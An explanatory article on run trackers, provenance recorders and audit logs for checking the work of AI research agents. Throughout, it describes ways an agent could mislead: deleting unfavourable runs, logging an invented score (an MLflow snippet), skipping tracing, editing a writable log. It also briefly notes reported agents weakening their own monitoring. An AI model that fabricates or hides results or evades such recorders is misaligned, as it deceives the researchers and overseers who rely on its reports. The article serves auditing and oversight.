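Weights & Biases hides a run's commit and the command that started it from people outside the team, even if the project is public. Readers who follow a link to a public project can therefore check the 83.0 against the logged metric, but they can't check it against the code unless the researcher publishes the commit separately.

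### Deleted runs

Suppose the AI research agent deletes run 0148, which scored 81.4 with the second seed. Databricks' MLflow reference page *Delete* says this marks the run for deletion. A blogger who writes as claudia explains that MLflow changes one database field from "active" to "deleted" and hides the run, but keeps its data and files. The call described in Databricks' *Restore Run* brings the run back with its metrics, settings and tags. An auditor should search for deleted runs as well as active ones, because an ordinary MLflow search returns only active runs. The auditor won't find the deleted run if someone has since used `mlflow gc`, which permanently removes deleted runs, according to a reply in *how do you permanently delete an experiment in mlflow*.

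Deletion in Weights & Biases can also be selective. Weights & Biases' *Delete runs* includes a short script that deletes every run in a project that meets a condition. The user can change the condition, for example to test accuracy below 82. If the user also deletes the files attached to a run, restoring the run does not bring them back. A new run can never reuse a deleted run's identifier, so the agent can't replace a run that a paper has already cited with a better one.

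An agent might delete runs without meaning to deceive anyone, for example while clearing away failed tests. PolicyLayer's *delete_run* describes a tool that lets AI agents delete MLflow runs with one call. PolicyLayer, a vendor, calls the deletion irreversible, but according to the tool's own definition the runs are recoverable. Either way, an AI research agent rarely needs this permission, because it can label a run as a test and leave it in place.

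### Data versions and recorded commands

A Git commit identifies the code, but Git handles large datasets badly. DVC (Data Version Control) puts a small text file in Git and the data elsewhere. When somebody runs `dvc add train.csv`, DVC computes a hash of the file, stores the contents in a cache under that hash and writes a file like this:

```
outs:
- md5: 5b1e7c...
  size: 48210377
  path: train.csv
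```

The researcher commits this small text file with the code, so the hash in the file ties the commit to one data snapshot. Anyone who checks out the commit and runs `dvc pull` gets the matching data, provided somebody has uploaded the cache to storage they can reach. Without the upload, the data exists only on the original machine. DVC uses MD5, an older hash that works well against accidental changes but is weaker than SHA-256 against deliberate falsification, because somebody who prepares both files can give two different files the same MD5 hash.

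DataLad, which builds on Git and a companion program called git-annex, records the command as well:

```
datalad run --input train.csv --output metrics.json \
        "python train.py --seed 42"
```

DataLad runs the command and saves the changed files in a new commit, whose message contains the command, its declared inputs and outputs, and its exit status. `datalad rerun` with the commit's identifier runs the command again, and Git shows whether the output changed. By default, DataLad will not run the command if the project has unsaved changes, so the result cannot depend on uncommitted edits to files in the project.

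If a command returns an error, DataLad does not create the commit automatically, so an AI research agent that just tries again leaves no entry for the failed run. DataLad also doesn't check that the declared inputs are complete. If `train.py` reads a second, undeclared file outside the project, the rerun may use a different version of that file.

### What a seed fixes

Even with the same code, data and command, a rerun may not reproduce `metrics.json` exactly. In training, the seed usually determines the initial weights, the order of the examples and any random changes to them, but not the order in which a GPU adds numbers.

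That order matters because computers round after each addition. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads, and for some operations the order in which the threads finish varies from run to run. Training feeds each result into the next step, so the differences can grow until two runs with the same seed have different test scores. PyTorch has a setting that permits only operations with repeatable results on the same hardware and software. It can slow training, and the program stops with an error if it needs an operation that has no repeatable version.

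NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, does not guarantee that its newer random generators will produce the same sequence from the same seed in every release. Repeating a run therefore requires a record of the software environment as well as the seed.

A perfectly repeatable run is still only one draw from the possible results. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether a language model can acquire a preference for cats from number sequences written by another model with that preference. They trained different numbers of the model's early layers, with three seeds each, and measured how strongly the trained model preferred cats:

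| Layers trained | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 | 41.9% | 29.4% | 51.4% | 40.9% |
| First 14 | 37.7% | 32.3% | 20.7% | 30.2% |

Training 14 layers looks better with seed 1 alone, but training six layers is better by more than ten points on average across seeds. Each seed's percentage comes from 5,000 responses, so most of the spread between seeds probably comes from training rather than measurement. A paper that reported only seed 1 could have a flawless run record and still lead readers to the wrong conclusion, so the record has to cover the other seeds.

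### Hosted models that change behind the same name

When an experiment calls a hosted model, the researcher does not control the hardware or the software version, and often does not control the seed. The software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* logs both the requested and the reported model name, which can show that a general name resolved to a particular version. But the reported name is declared by the provider. If the provider changes the model and returns the old name, the two names match and the record does not show the change.

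As a second protection, the same software can run an experiment's trials in a random order, generated from a seed. If an AI research agent runs all the trials with an old prompt on Monday and all those with a new prompt on Tuesday, and the provider updates the model overnight, the update will look like an effect of the prompt. With a random order, both prompts have some trials before the update and some after it. The researcher can then use the recorded start times to look for a change in scores at a particular moment, even if the model's name never changed.

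Syed and Silaghi (2026), in *Pollard*, distinguish between replaying an AI agent's experiment and rerunning it. Pollard is a program that stores the results of an agent's model and tool calls. Its strict replay mode never contacts the model, and returns a stored result only if the request and the steps before it match. It made no outside calls across 155 tests. Replay lets readers follow what happened but provides no new evidence about the model, so ten replays of a stored response still count as one sample.

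Syed and Silaghi treat an independent rerun with hosted models as a new random experiment rather than an exact repeat. If a paper reports 83 correct answers out of 100 and a rerun gives 79, the difference doesn't establish that the 83 was false. Several repeats would show how much scores normally vary, and the stored responses would show whether the original answers added up to 83. Sometimes a rerun is impossible, as in two of their trials, where Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a preliminary request to count tokens but was then unavailable for the trial itself.

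### How AI research agents use these records

It matters a lot whether an AI research agent can start an experiment without creating a record. At Poolside, which developed the Laguna models, researchers write every run's inputs and configuration as code and commit it to a single repository. They launch any job by registering its configuration in Dagster, a program that schedules tasks and tracks which results depend on which, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*. AI agents launch jobs the same way. They have access to the records of earlier work, and they design and run *ablations* (experiments that remove or change one component to measure its effect), look for faults and analyse results.

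This arrangement solves two of the problems above, because the configuration is already in a commit when the run starts and nobody has to remember to add tracker calls to each new script. Poolside can also trace a token (a word or part of a word) in the training data back through filtering and rewriting to its source document. This is the company's description of its own system, not a test of how often work bypasses it. The AI agent still chooses which registered runs to include when it summarises the results.

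Du and Chung used an instruction for the same purpose. They built Station, an environment in which several AI research agents run experiments and write papers for one another, and compared it with a system based on OpenAI's Codex. The prompt for the Codex system requires it to start all experiments through one launcher, which records their status and duration. Station's own agents instead submit requests to a coding assistant, which runs the experiments and returns reports.

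The launcher's main purpose was to give the two systems comparable experiment time. The Codex agent could not finish until the launcher's total reached a minimum, about 44 hours for one of the tasks. Only runs through the launcher counted, so the agent had a reason to use it as instructed. Failed runs counted too. But nothing beyond the instruction kept the agent from running a quick test outside the launcher, and the only drawback would be a little uncounted time.

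The same prompt requires a *registry*, a file with the hypothesis, data split, test, outputs and status of each approach. The agent must distinguish supported approaches from falsified and blocked ones, record seeds, and link each substantive conclusion in its final report to specific experiments or logs. Comparing this declared record with the observed record in the launcher's log could expose an experiment that the agent ran but left out of the registry.

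Station's final reports are harder to trace. Du and Chung told the AI agent that writes them to base every number on the stored records but to remove internal experiment identifiers. They also allowed it to leave out negative results unless these matter to the main story. These choices make the reports easier for outsiders to read, but a reader who doubts a number has to search the stored records for its source run, even though the system had an identifier for it. The search is possible because Du and Chung published the experiment data and the agents' complete dialogues, but keeping the identifiers in an appendix would have made it much shorter.

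Many developers publish less than this. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 20 of the 24 systems (83%) have published code and nine (38%) have seeds or execution traces. The survey covers work published from 2023 to June 2026, plus a few older or related systems for contrast. Leaving out five systems from neighbouring fields such as chemistry raises the 38% only slightly, to eight out of 19 (42%).

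The 38% is generous because releasing either seeds or traces was enough to count. Of the two, ResearchAgent's developers released only seeds and AI Scientist-v2's developers released only traces. The developers of 16 of the 24 systems disclosed how they selected results, but that doesn't show readers the results they left out. One person did the main classification, and Ding and colleagues did not check whether the published code runs. A second person classified ten of the systems from their abstracts alone and agreed with the first on 90% of the judgements about released material but only 60% of those about selection, so the figures on code and traces are more reliable than the one on selection.

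### Do trackers record only what their user chooses?

Trackers collect times, commits, printed output and hardware use without the researcher or agent choosing each one, so this objection is wrong if taken literally. It is much stronger for whole runs, because if a run never calls the tracker, nothing in the tracker's list shows that the run is missing.

Syed and Silaghi ran small test programs while a separate program counted the model and tool calls. When they connected Pollard to both kinds of call, it recorded all 360. When they connected it only to the model calls, it missed all 120 tool calls, and when they connected it only to the tools, it missed all 240 model calls. The test programs behaved the same way each time, so nobody could have detected the omissions by looking at the programs' results.

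Trackers also accept false values. An AI research agent can create a run with an accuracy of 85.0 like this:

```
with mlflow.start_run():
    mlflow.log_metric("test_accuracy", 85.0)
```

If an agent's script logs an invented score without training a model, MLflow will store the number and mark the run as FINISHED. The fields that trackers record automatically make the deception harder to hide. The run would last less than a second, Weights & Biases would show an idle GPU, and the invented score would be visible in the code if the agent committed the script. An agent could still do a real but worse training run and change only the logged score, which would leave plausible times and hardware use. ReproZip and noWorkflow would help more in that case, because they create their records by observing the program as it runs.

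Trackers work best against honest errors. If the AI research agent copies a validation score into a column of test scores, somebody can look up run 0147 and see both metrics under their own names. Trackers also help against selective reporting, although they make it easier too. One of MLflow's sample queries sorts an experiment's runs by validation loss and returns only the best. Without the limit of one result, the same query lists every run in the experiment that is still active, including run 0148.

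Researchers can make the tracker's list of runs more trustworthy by keeping the tracker on a server where the AI research agent can add runs but not delete them or change finished ones. They can then compare that list with the cluster's list of jobs. A training job that used a GPU for two and a half hours but has no entry in the tracker needs an explanation.

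## ReproZip and noWorkflow: records captured by watching the program

A tracker records only what the experiment's code logs. The alternative is to run the experiment under separate software that observes the program. To open a file or start another program, a program must make a request to the operating system, known as a *system call*, which other software can record. ReproZip records system calls, while noWorkflow works inside Python. Both are older than AI research agents, but they work the same way whether a person or an agent wrote the script.

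### How ReproZip traces and packs a run

To trace a run, the researcher or AI research agent puts `reprozip trace` in front of the usual command, as in `reprozip trace python train.py`. As the program runs, ReproZip records system calls such as `open`, `read`, `write` and `execve`, which starts another program (Chirigati, Shasha and Freire, 2013). From these it builds a tree of processes, with the original command at the root and each other process branching from the one that started it. Each entry lists the process's command-line arguments, its working folder, and the files it read and wrote. The 2013 version collected the calls with a Linux tool called SystemTap. According to ReproZip's documentation, the current version uses ptrace, a Linux feature that lets one program monitor another, and runs only on Linux.

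When the program ends, ReproZip writes a configuration file that lists the command, environment variables, data files and libraries needed to repeat the run. The user can edit the list, for example to leave out a large dataset that readers can download elsewhere. `reprozip pack` then copies the listed files into one bundle. On another computer, a companion program unpacks the bundle into a separate folder and adjusts the file paths so the experiment uses the packed libraries instead of the ones already installed. In one example, the bundle was about 40 MB, compared with about 3 GB for a copy of a whole virtual machine.

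A ReproZip bundle doesn't guarantee the same result if the program has random elements, and it may not run on a different type of processor. *Toward Long-Term and Archivable Reproducibility* (2020) criticises ReproZip for copying software without recording how it was built. If an AI research agent compiles its own GPU code before the traced run, the bundle will contain the compiled file but not necessarily its source.

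ReproZip copies files when the user packs them, not when the program reads them. If the agent edits `train.csv` in between, the bundle will contain a version that the run never used. Packing immediately after each run largely avoids this.

### How noWorkflow records a Python script

ReproZip's tree can show that Python read a file, but not which part of the script read it. *noWorkflow* (Murta, Braganholo and colleagues, 2014) addresses this without changes to the script. The user types `now run train.py` instead of `python train.py`.

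Before the run starts, noWorkflow stores the script and its function definitions. It also records the operating system, the environment variables and every library the script depends on, including libraries that other libraries load. The paper's example is a 39-line weather script that imports four modules but depends on 703. Updating any of them could change the result even if the script stays the same.

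During the run, noWorkflow uses Python's built-in profiler to record function calls, with their arguments, return values and times. The weather script made 156,086 calls, so noWorkflow keeps only those to or from functions that the script defines. This filter alone would miss any file that a library opened, so noWorkflow also replaces Python's `open` function with its own version, which copies the file's contents, calls the real `open`, and then copies the contents again. It keeps a list of the functions in progress so that it can link each file to the function that opened it. It names each copy by the hash of its contents, so it stores identical files only once.

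The return values that noWorkflow records could expose a falsification that a tracker would accept. Suppose the script's `test()` function returns 81.4, but the next line logs 83.0 to the tracker. noWorkflow stores 81.4 as the function's return value and 83.0 as an argument to the logging call. A ReproZip bundle would contain the altered script, but somebody would have to read the code to notice the discrepancy.

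noWorkflow has blind spots of its own. A library with compiled code can open a file without going through Python's `open`, in which case ReproZip would record the file but noWorkflow might not. In 2017, Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, in *noWorkflow*, described ways to keep the record small. By default, the tool records function calls only from the main script, and it skips functions and variables whose names begin with an underscore. These are sensible ways to save space, but an AI research agent that renamed `test()` to `_test()` would also remove the return value from the record, perhaps without meaning to.

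### A script that reads an undeclared cache

The AI research agent from the earlier examples might use a script like this one, which saves its processed data so that later runs can skip a slow step:

```
mlflow.log_param("dataset", "train.csv")

if os.path.exists("cache/features.pkl"):
    with open("cache/features.pkl", "rb") as f:
        features = pickle.load(f)
else:
    features = make_features("train.csv")
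    save(features, "cache/features.pkl")

accuracy = train_and_test(features, seed=42)
mlflow.log_metric("test_accuracy", accuracy)
save(accuracy, "metrics.json")
```

Run 0147 scored 83.0. The agent then found that `train.csv` contained some test examples, removed them, committed the corrected file and trained again as run 0151. The new run also scored 83.0, and the agent wrote in the paper that removing the overlap made no difference. But run 0151 had used cached features from the old file.

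The tracker's record of run 0151 looks fine. It has the new commit, the dataset name `train.csv`, seed 42 and an accuracy of 83.0. The relevant part of ReproZip's configuration file, leaving out the tracker's own files, would look roughly like this:

```
inputs_outputs:
- name: features.pkl
  path: /home/lab/cache/features.pkl
  read_by_runs: [0]
  written_by_runs: []
- name: metrics.json
  path: /home/lab/metrics.json
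  read_by_runs: []
  written_by_runs: [0]
```

The program read a file the agent didn't declare and never opened the file the agent declared. A short script could compare the two records after every run and flag both kinds of difference.

An undeclared cache isn't necessarily an error, since it could have been built from the current data. Here, noWorkflow's copies would show that it wasn't, because `features.pkl` had the same hash in both runs and run 0147 had created it from the old `train.csv`. noWorkflow's `access_influence` query also lists the files that may have influenced a given output. For run 0151's `metrics.json`, the list would include the cache but not `train.csv`.

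The evidence would be less clear if the script had passed the contents of `train.csv` to MLflow's `log_input`. The script would have opened the file to do this, so the trace would list both files as inputs without showing that only the cache reached the model. The cache would still be noticeable as a file the script read but did not declare.

Repeating the run would not expose the error. ReproZip would pack the cache along with the script, and a reviewer who unpacked the bundle would probably get 83.0 again. Someone who downloaded only the published code and `train.csv` would not have the cache, and might get a lower score without knowing why.

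### Recording in the storage system or the kernel

ReproZip and noWorkflow record a run only if somebody starts it through them. ReproZip has an `--overwrite` option that discards the previous trace, so an AI research agent could trace ten runs and keep only the best. Provenance-aware storage and whole-system capture avoid this by recording every program on the machine.

PASS (Provenance-Aware Storage Systems) builds the recorder into the storage system. Chirigati and colleagues explain that PASS keeps an audit trail in a searchable database and can generate a script that recreates a file, but the script works only in the original environment. CamFlow records from inside the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles system calls. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017) describes two modes, one for recording the whole system and one for recording only selected activity.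 In whole-system mode, an AI research agent can't avoid the recorder by leaving two words out of a command, and would need enough control over the machine to switch the recorder off.

Recorders at this level describe the same event differently. *ProvMark* (2019) shows three of them producing different graphs for the same request to rename a file. PROV doesn't define how to record operating-system events or when such a record is complete, so it doesn't resolve these differences. They matter because many programs write results to a temporary file and then rename it. A query that finds the run that produced `metrics.json` with one recorder may need rewriting for another.

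Installation is another obstacle. In *A benchmark suite and performance analysis of user-space provenance collectors*, Grayson, Aguilar and colleagues (2024) found 45 recorders that work at the system level. They had no access to PASS's source code, and CamFlow requires a custom kernel, which ordinary users of a shared cluster usually can't install.

### How much tracing slows a run

Grayson and colleagues got nine recorders to work, at least in part, and measured five that could handle all their tests. They ran every test three times with each recorder. The table gives the extra running time as a percentage, so 100 means the program took twice as long. The last row is a geometric mean over all kinds of test, including those not listed.

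| Workload | fsatrace | CARE | strace | RR | ReproZip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLAST, a search of genetic sequences | 0 | 2 | 2 | 93 | 8 |
| Processor-heavy calculations | 5 | 9 | 16 | 49 | 75 |
| Data science in a notebook | 4 | 15 | 32 | 20 | 174 |
| Data science in Python scripts | 5 | 85 | 84 | 150 | 346 |
| Copying files | 37 | 641 | 380 | 232 | 5,791 |
| All tests | 0 | 45 | 66 | 146 | 193 |

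The figures vary because the overhead depends mainly on how often a program makes system calls. *Imaging SKA-Scale data in three different computing environments* (2015), a study of radio-astronomy software, reports that strace's overhead is under 10% for hundreds of calls per second and over 100% for tens of thousands. Run 0147, which took 2 hours 35 minutes, would take about 12 minutes longer with ReproZip at the BLAST rate and almost nine hours longer at the rate for Python scripts. A long training run that spends most of its time on the GPU is probably closer to the BLAST rate, unless it reads millions of small image files, but this is a guess because the tests didn't include machine-learning workflows.

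fsatrace is fast because it replaces the standard library functions that programs use to open files, which avoids interrupting the program at each system call. But it records only file operations and not which process started which. This method can also break programs. Barnstorf (2026), in *Application-agnostic Provenance Auditing for HPC Systems Using libc Interposition*, a bachelor's thesis, built a similar recorder for computing clusters. It worked for ordinary C and Python programs, but even a minimal version caused repeatable crashes in highly concurrent ones.

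Kernel capture can add much less overhead than ReproZip. On Postmark, a test that handles many small files, CamFlow added at most 11%, while Grayson and colleagues measured 1,733% for ReproZip. These figures come from different studies, so the ratio between them isn't reliable. Low-level capture can also have high overhead. *Are we there yet?* (2023) measured three widely used recorders for security monitoring and found overheads of up to 821% for a web server on single-core machines. The recorders wrote only to memory in these tests, so writing to a disk would probably have taken longer.

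### Large logs, private data and missing context

Automatic records can be very large. *Scientific Workflows and Provenance* (2013) notes that provenance data can be larger than an experiment's inputs and outputs combined. Much of it is irrelevant to any particular question. For example, the 703 modules listed for the weather script include the one that might explain a changed result, but nothing in the list identifies it.

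System-call traces also show too many dependencies. If one process reads twenty files and writes two, the trace doesn't show which inputs affected which output. An AI research agent that runs as a single process all day may read hundreds of files before it writes the paper, and the trace would connect the paper to all of them. Function-level records like noWorkflow's can narrow down the dependencies, but only within a Python script.

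Exposing private data is a more immediate risk. ReproZip's configuration file includes environment variables, where programmers often keep passwords for online services, and its bundle may include confidential data. The documentation tells users to remove sensitive information before sharing a bundle. An AI research agent that publishes its bundles automatically would need a separate check for such information.

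Neither tool can record what happens on someone else's computer. If an experiment calls a hosted model, ReproZip can't pack the model, and a rerun will try to contact the same server. noWorkflow doesn't capture network traffic directly, but it records the call to the function that made the request. If the script defines a function `ask_model(prompt)`, noWorkflow will record the prompt as its argument and the response as its return value, but not the provider's hardware, software or model version.

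A trace doesn't record what a file means or why the program used it. It can show that the script used to make a table opened `metrics.json`. But if that file contains both a validation score of 83.0 and a test score of 81.9, the trace doesn't show whether the agent copied the wrong one.

### Operating-system tracing for AI agents

Two recent tools try to recover some of the reasons behind system calls by connecting them to an AI agent's exchanges with its language model. Both use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel without replacing it. *AgentSight* (2025) monitors the agent's network traffic and system calls, then matches the two. Unlike Flowcept, it doesn't require the programmer to add markers to the agent's code.

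*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this matching fails when an action happens later or in a process that the agent didn't start itself. An AI research agent often works this way, for example by writing `train_v2.py` in the morning for a job scheduler to run at night. AgentLoupe gives every model exchange a label inside the kernel and attaches the label to the processes, files and network connections that result from it. `train_v2.py` would carry the label of the exchange that produced it and pass that label to the process that later runs it. If the scheduler sent the job to another machine, the label would have to go with it, which is a harder problem than the one Bao and colleagues describe.

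AgentLoupe's reported average overhead is below 8%, low enough to leave the tool on permanently. Its case studies cover attacks that outlast the agent's original process, not research runs, so its accuracy on experiments is unknown. AgentLoupe also reads the agent's messages unencrypted, which puts more private data in the record. The model's stated reason for an action deserves the same caution as GPT-4o's did in the PROV-AGENT test.

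### Checking declared and automatic records against each other

| | Declared record | Automatic record |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Contains only what somebody chose to log | Contains unexpected files and libraries too, but only for runs and events that the recorder covers |
| Meaning | Can name the dataset, the metric and the purpose | Mostly paths, processes and function calls |
| Effort | Every new script needs logging code | Little work beforehand, but slower runs and more sorting afterwards |
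| Resistance to omission | Weak: leaving out one line is enough | Stronger, especially if the recorder covers the whole machine and the agent can't switch it off |

Declared records and system-call traces are most useful together because they tend to fail for different reasons. An AI research agent can forget to declare a cache, but the trace still records the program reading it. The trace also lists hundreds of irrelevant files, so the agent's declaration that the run used `train.csv` gives a checker something specific to look for. In the cache example, neither record would have revealed the error alone, because the tracker's list looked normal and the trace showed only an ordinary file read.

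Some tools already combine the two approaches. Sumatra, which Murta and colleagues compare with noWorkflow, records software modules automatically but data files only if the user specifies them, so it would have missed the cache. *YesWorkflow* (2015) instead describes a tool that relies on researchers to annotate a script with its main steps and how data should flow between them. Pimentel and colleagues have linked this tool with noWorkflow, so researchers can compare the intended flow with the files and functions the script used.

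The same comparison works for whole runs, like the earlier check of the tracker against the cluster's job list. A whole-system record would also include runs that the agent started without submitting a job.

This works against deliberate falsification only if the automatic record is outside the AI research agent's control. Balakrishnan, Bytheway and colleagues warn in *Towards Secure User-space Provenance Capture* that a program can evade a recorder that runs inside it with the same privileges, or feed it false information. Grayson and colleagues consider such recorders adequate for scientific work where nobody is trying to cheat. That is reasonable for honest errors like the one with the cache, but an agent can hide a run by starting it without `now run`. A kernel recorder that only an administrator can change is much harder to avoid.

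Two independent records can agree and both be wrong. Suppose `data.csv` contains both the validation and the test examples, and the script evaluates the model on the validation rows but labels the score as test accuracy. The tracker and the trace will both list `data.csv` and point to the same `metrics.json`. Somebody has to read the code that selects the rows to find the error.

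## K-Dense BYOK: a log the agent has no tool to write

K-Dense BYOK, a free, open-source research assistant, keeps a declared record and an observed record of the same work. Its AI research agent writes the declared record, a notebook about what it was trying to do and what it concluded. The application around the agent writes the observed record, a log of what the agent did. The assistant runs on the researcher's own computer, and BYOK ("bring your own keys") means the researcher supplies access to a language model. Brueckner and colleagues, who work for the company behind K-Dense BYOK, describe version 0.9.14, released on 2 September 2026.

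They had earlier tested nine language models on scientists' requests, and their AI judges found overclaiming in 31.4% of assessments. Readers can check an agent's claims against a log, though the log can't stop the agent from overclaiming.

### The agent's notebook

Each notebook entry is a hypothesis, a method, an observation, a decision or a note, and can cite files. Suppose the agent enters the hypothesis that the new learning-rate schedule raises test accuracy. After run 0147 scores 83.0, the agent adds an observation that supports the hypothesis, and the notebook displays the hypothesis as "supported".

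This status depends only on the most recent observation that counts for or against the hypothesis. If five runs counted against it and a sixth counted in favour, the notebook would display "supported". The five earlier observations would remain in the notebook, because the agent can correct an entry only by adding a new one, which leaves the original visible but struck through. But the notebook is a declared record, so the agent may never have written an entry for an unfavourable run.

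### How the application writes the log

Every tool call by the agent adds one line to a plain-text file in the project folder. The line gives the tool, its inputs, the time, the language model in use, and the files read and written, each with a SHA-256 hash. A simplified, invented extract might look like this:

```
09:10  write file   train.py                    wrote train.py      4be0...
09:12  run command  python train.py --seed 42   wrote metrics.json  c07b...
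15:00  run command  python plot.py              wrote accuracy.png  71ce...
```

The first line is easy to produce because the tool for writing files takes the file's name as input. A command is harder to log because `python plot.py` doesn't show which files the script will change. The application therefore compares the working folder before and after the command and hashes any file whose size or modification time has changed. The comparison misses a file if the command rewrites it without changing either one.

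This method also can't detect a file that a command only reads, because reading leaves the contents unchanged. In the earlier example of the undeclared cache, ReproZip would have listed `features.pkl` as an input of run 0151, while K-Dense BYOK's folder comparison would have found only the new `metrics.json`.

The application marks any step whose record is incomplete. It compares at most 20,000 files, hashes none larger than 512 MB, keeps at most 200 file links per step and shortens tool inputs longer than 4 KB. Files of trained model weights are often larger than 512 MB, and for those the log has only the size and timestamp.

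### Observed, inferred and declared links

The application labels every link between a step and a file. A link is *observed* if the tool named the file, or if the folder comparison found a change that no neighbouring step could have made. If another step could have made the change, the link is *inferred*. A link supported only by the agent's own report is *declared*, and the application never upgrades that label.

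Inferred links can arise because the comparison runs in the background. A researcher can have up to ten chats working in the same folder, so two training scripts may finish before the application has compared anything. If both write to `metrics.json`, the application can't tell which script produced the final version. The "inferred" label means that a number from this file may be attributed to the wrong script.

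The agent can also pass work to *specialists*, helper agents with their own instructions. The application reconstructs a specialist's steps afterwards from the specialist's own record, instead of monitoring the work live, and hashes the files when it collects them. If a file's hash still matches later, the file hasn't changed since collection, but it could have changed between the specialist's work and the collection.

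### A figure redrawn after a bug fix

The labels indicate where a file came from. The hashes are mainly meant to catch the accident described earlier, in which an agent redraws a figure that its notebook already cites.

Suppose the agent draws `accuracy.png` at 15:00, as in the extract. At 15:05 it writes in the notebook that the new schedule was ahead throughout training, citing the figure. An hour later it notices that `plot.py` used validation accuracy instead of test accuracy. It fixes the script and redraws the figure under the same name, and now the two curves cross near the end. The log gains a new line with a different hash for `accuracy.png`.

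The application flags the citation because the entry is older than the latest version of the file. It also reports each cited file as *current* if the contents match the recorded version, *stale* if they have changed, and *unverified* if it can't tell, for instance because a model file is too large to hash.

A flagged citation may still be correct. If the agent had changed only the colours of the curves, the hash would have changed too, so somebody has to compare the entry with the new figure. They may not be able to see the old figure, because it can't be recovered from its hash.

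The flag covers citations in the notebook but not numbers in a paper, so if the agent had already copied a validation score from the first figure into its manuscript, the application would not flag the sentence. The application can draft a Methods section from the notebook entries, but a version that draws on the log is not yet available.

### Gaps in the log

The log lacks several fields of a complete run record, including the seed and the versions of Python and its libraries. It records a seed passed in the command, such as `--seed 42`, among the tool's inputs, but not one set inside the script. Brueckner and colleagues call the missing environment information the largest gap and plan to close it first.

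Jobs on rented cloud machines don't appear in the log. Those machines can have GPUs, so a log might contain all of an agent's small tests and plots but not the training run behind the 83.0. The application saves a separate record of each remote job so that it can find the job after a restart, and an auditor could start with that record. The log also follows delegation only one level down. If a specialist passes part of its work to another specialist, neither the log nor the notebook includes the second specialist's session.

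The agent may still be able to change the log, even though it has no tool for writing to it. The log is an ordinary file in the project folder, and the agent can run commands with the researcher's permissions, so it could delete the line for an unfavourable run with a single command.

The paper's title describes the notebook as "hash-chained". In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so if an old entry is changed, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The paper describes hashes of files but no chain between entries. Even with a chain, an agent that could rewrite the whole file could hide a change by recomputing the hashes, unless an outside party had signed the chain, as in K-Veritas. Developers have reported AI agents weakening their own monitoring, which is a reason to keep the log where agents can't change it, for example under a different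 user account.

### Three platforms and twenty prompts

In July 2026, Brueckner and colleagues compared K-Dense BYOK with two commercial platforms, Anthropic's Claude Science and Phylo's Biomni Lab. They ran each of 20 research prompts once on every platform, with no follow-up. One prompt asked which 20 bridges engineers should have inspected first after the 2014 South Napa earthquake. K-Dense BYOK and Claude Science both used Claude Opus 4.8, while Phylo doesn't disclose which model Biomni Lab uses.

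Each platform delivered a folder of files, or *bundle*, for every prompt. An AI judge, Grok 4.5, scored the 60 bundles for scientific quality and for research execution, which covers whether someone else could regenerate the results and trace them to their sources. An automated check also listed each bundle's contents.

| | K-Dense BYOK | Claude Science | Biomni Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 86.0% | 74.8% | 64.9% |
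| Research execution | 64.5% | 26.0% | 38.3% |
| Record of the software environment | 20 of 20 bundles | None | None |
| Command that regenerates the results | Most bundles | None | A few bundles |
| List of files with hashes | Rare | None | None |

K-Dense BYOK had the highest execution score on each of the 20 prompts, even when its science was no better. On a prompt about choosing 25 US counties for heat-resilience grants, it and Claude Science both scored 100% for scientific quality, but K-Dense BYOK scored 70% for execution and Claude Science scored 50%. On a prompt about coral bleaching, Claude Science scored higher for scientific quality (85% to 82%) but lower for execution (34% to 62%).

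There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of these gaps. Brueckner and colleagues built one of the three systems, wrote the scoring rules and ran the test themselves. They used a single judge, which scored each bundle once and could tell from the files which platform had produced it. They report a 95% interval of 60.6 to 68.2 for K-Dense BYOK's execution score, but that interval reflects only variation between prompts, not how much the judge's scores would change if it scored the same bundles again.

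The scoring rules also affect the gap. A platform with neither regeneration nor environment records can score at most 48%, since these account for 13 of the 25 execution points. None of the 20 prompts asked for these items, so the test measured whether a platform supplied them without being asked. Claude Science might well have provided a list of package versions if a researcher had requested one. The inventory is more convincing than the scores because it uses yes-or-no checks, but it also covers only what platforms supplied without being asked.

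The comparison provides no evidence about how well K-Dense BYOK's log works, because the judge and the inventory covered the delivered files, not the log. The environment records that helped K-Dense BYOK win were files the agent wrote, so they are declared records.

### The records inside Claude Science

Claude Science keeps the environment record that was missing from its bundles. In its documentation, Anthropic describes a Provenance panel for every saved version of a figure, dataset or report. The panel has five tabs:

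- the conversation around the save
- a script that reproduces the file
- a log of every command that ran
- the environment, with the version of every installed package
- the findings of an automatic reviewer

Anthropic tells users to trust the log if it disagrees with the script. The record was not added after the July test, since Anthropic's earlier launch announcement already described figures that come with their code and environment. Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that the application may have kept such records, but they did not open its interface to check.

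In some ways this record is stronger than K-Dense BYOK's log. According to Anthropic's glossary, saving a file again adds a version and leaves the old one intact, so a reader could compare both versions of `accuracy.png`. The agent's code also runs in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment. Anthropic says that on macOS and Linux the code can by default write only to certain places, such as the session's workspace, the project's artifacts folder and folders the user has opened to it. Anthropic doesn't list the application's database among these places, so the agent's code probably can't edit records stored there.

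The log in the panel contains only the steps that produced that version of the file. If run 0148 contributed nothing to the figure, anyone looking for it would have to search the whole session's notebook.

The reviewer is a separate AI agent that compares claims with the execution record. It looks for results the first agent reported without running anything, and for values that contradict the file they came from. Anthropic notes that the reviewer does not rerun analyses, so it could catch an 83.0 that the first agent had mistyped, but it would not discover that a second seed gives 81.4.

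All this helps the person who has the application open. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute, who had early access and used it mainly for literature reviews, told The Scientist that it gives "much more information about provenance". Suppose the user in the learning-rate example emails `accuracy.png` and a report to a colleague, who wants to know which run produced the 83.0 and which version of PyTorch it used. Both answers are in the panel, but the panel is on the sender's computer. Anthropic keeps no copy of projects in the user's account, and the file that "Export session" creates is for technical support and can't be loaded on another computer.

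The colleague has to ask the sender, whose own result is in question. An honest sender can look up the answer if the computer still works and nobody has deleted the project, but a dishonest one can describe the panel however they like. Either way, the colleague can't search the record for things they didn't know to ask about, such as a second run.

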